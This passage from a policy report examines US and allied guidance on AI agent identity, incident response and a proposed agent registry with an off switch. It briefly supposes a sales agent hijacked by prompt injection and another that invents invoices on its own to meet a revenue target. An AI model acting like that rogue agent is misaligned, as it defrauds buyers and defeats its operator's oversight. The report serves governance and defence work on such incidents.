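US guidance deals best with agents that one organisation controls. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative to promote industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST's concept paper that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), treated how a company might identify its agents as an open question. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may be. Its initial scope therefore excludes the supplier's agent on the open internet.

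NIST followed in October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

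Also in October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, including coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that use them.

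The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection therefore count as instructed. The definition excludes the hijacked sales agent but would include a sales agent that invented invoices to meet a revenue target. This is close to this report's distinction between hijacked and rogue agents. The distinction helps an investigator, but the manufacturer sees the same false invoice in both cases and needs a warning before anyone knows the cause.

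NIST may keep a similar division when it updates its general guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should share them.

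Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes is an executive at a security company, but the objection has some merit. Although the practices tell developers to contact affected parties, they are voluntary, so they give the manufacturer no right to a warning.

Other rules can still require a report. Data protection laws in many countries cover personal data breaches whether a person or an agent caused them, though a false invoice that exposes no personal data might not count. A contract can fill some of that gap. Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on notifying others of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The manufacturer could require its suppliers to report a hijacked agent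 within a day, but it couldn't require this of a stranger on the internet.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Reid and colleagues list it among guidance on single agents, and they treat that guidance as a starting point for governing groups of agents.

### How much the existing frameworks cover

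*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* checks 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all the frameworks, coverage was weakest for unpredictable behaviour and data leakage, and five threats were not covered at all.

The 65.3% probably overstates how much OWASP covers. The study uses a three-point scale with an expected average of at least 2, and reports that no framework covers a majority of any category. These statements are consistent if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, and a framework that covered no threats would still get 33%. If the scale ran from 0 to 2 instead, OWASP's score would be about 48%.

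The list of threats is also open to question because a generative AI model produced the initial 1,700 or so candidates, which the researchers reduced with the help of expert review. The nine categories are technical ones, such as injection and memory poisoning, so even full coverage wouldn't settle who may suspend another firm's agent.

### A central registry and an off switch

A central registry would give every agent an identity that any buyer could check. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare the problem to website security, where the free, automated service Let's Encrypt made certificates almost universal. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government doesn't yet have a unified ID system, even for its own agencies.

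With a registry, one report about the sales agent could warn buyers on every marketplace. If the registry also checked who owned each agent, a fraudster would find it harder to pose as many independent suppliers (a Sybil attack). A shut-off power would go further by letting somebody halt an agent, or a group of agents, on all platforms at once. No single operator can do this now, and Reid and colleagues note that an operator who tried might lack legal protection for the disruption it caused.

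The registry would be a valuable target. Anyone who stole its signing key could create credentials for fake suppliers or cancel those of real ones. If buyers had to contact the registry before every payment, an outage would also stop honest trade.

How much the registry could learn about its users depends on how it handles cancelled credentials. If the manufacturer checks with the registry each time an invoice arrives, a cancellation takes effect immediately, but the registry learns who trades with whom. If the manufacturer can check a credential without contacting the registry, the registry learns less, but a cancelled credential keeps working until it expires. A 24-hour credential cancelled at a random time would work for another 12 hours on average. Making credentials expire sooner shortens the delay, but Reid and colleagues warn that frequent renewal doesn't suit agents that run for long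 periods. The registry could instead publish a list of cancelled credentials for everyone to download each hour, which would cut the delay to about an hour without revealing which suppliers a buyer was checking.

Exclusion is harder to prevent through design. A registry that checks owners' identities might ask for state documents, a phone number or a credit card, which some small or foreign suppliers may not have in an accepted form. If every marketplace relied on the same registry, a supplier it rejected by mistake could not sell on any of them. A government could also press the registry to remove a firm for political reasons.

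A registry couldn't switch off an agent running on its owner's computer. It could only tell others to refuse the agent, which could still deal with anyone who didn't check the registry. The agents most likely to cause trouble also have the least reason to register. An off switch would be more powerful where a company hosts the agent or its model, but a mistake there would also do more harm. When faulty agents are rare, most alarms can be false, so an automatic off switch could stop more healthy agents than faulty ones.

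A common credential format with several issuers seems safer than a single registry. If thieves broke into one issuer, marketplaces could stop accepting its credentials, and a supplier rejected by one issuer could apply to another. However, a careless issuer could admit fraudsters, and cancellations would have to reach more places. A shut-off power is easier to justify if it is narrow and temporary. For example, if several buyers reported the same new account number, marketplaces could hold payments to that account for two days. This would stop the £9,400 from reaching the thief without shutting the supplier out of the market.
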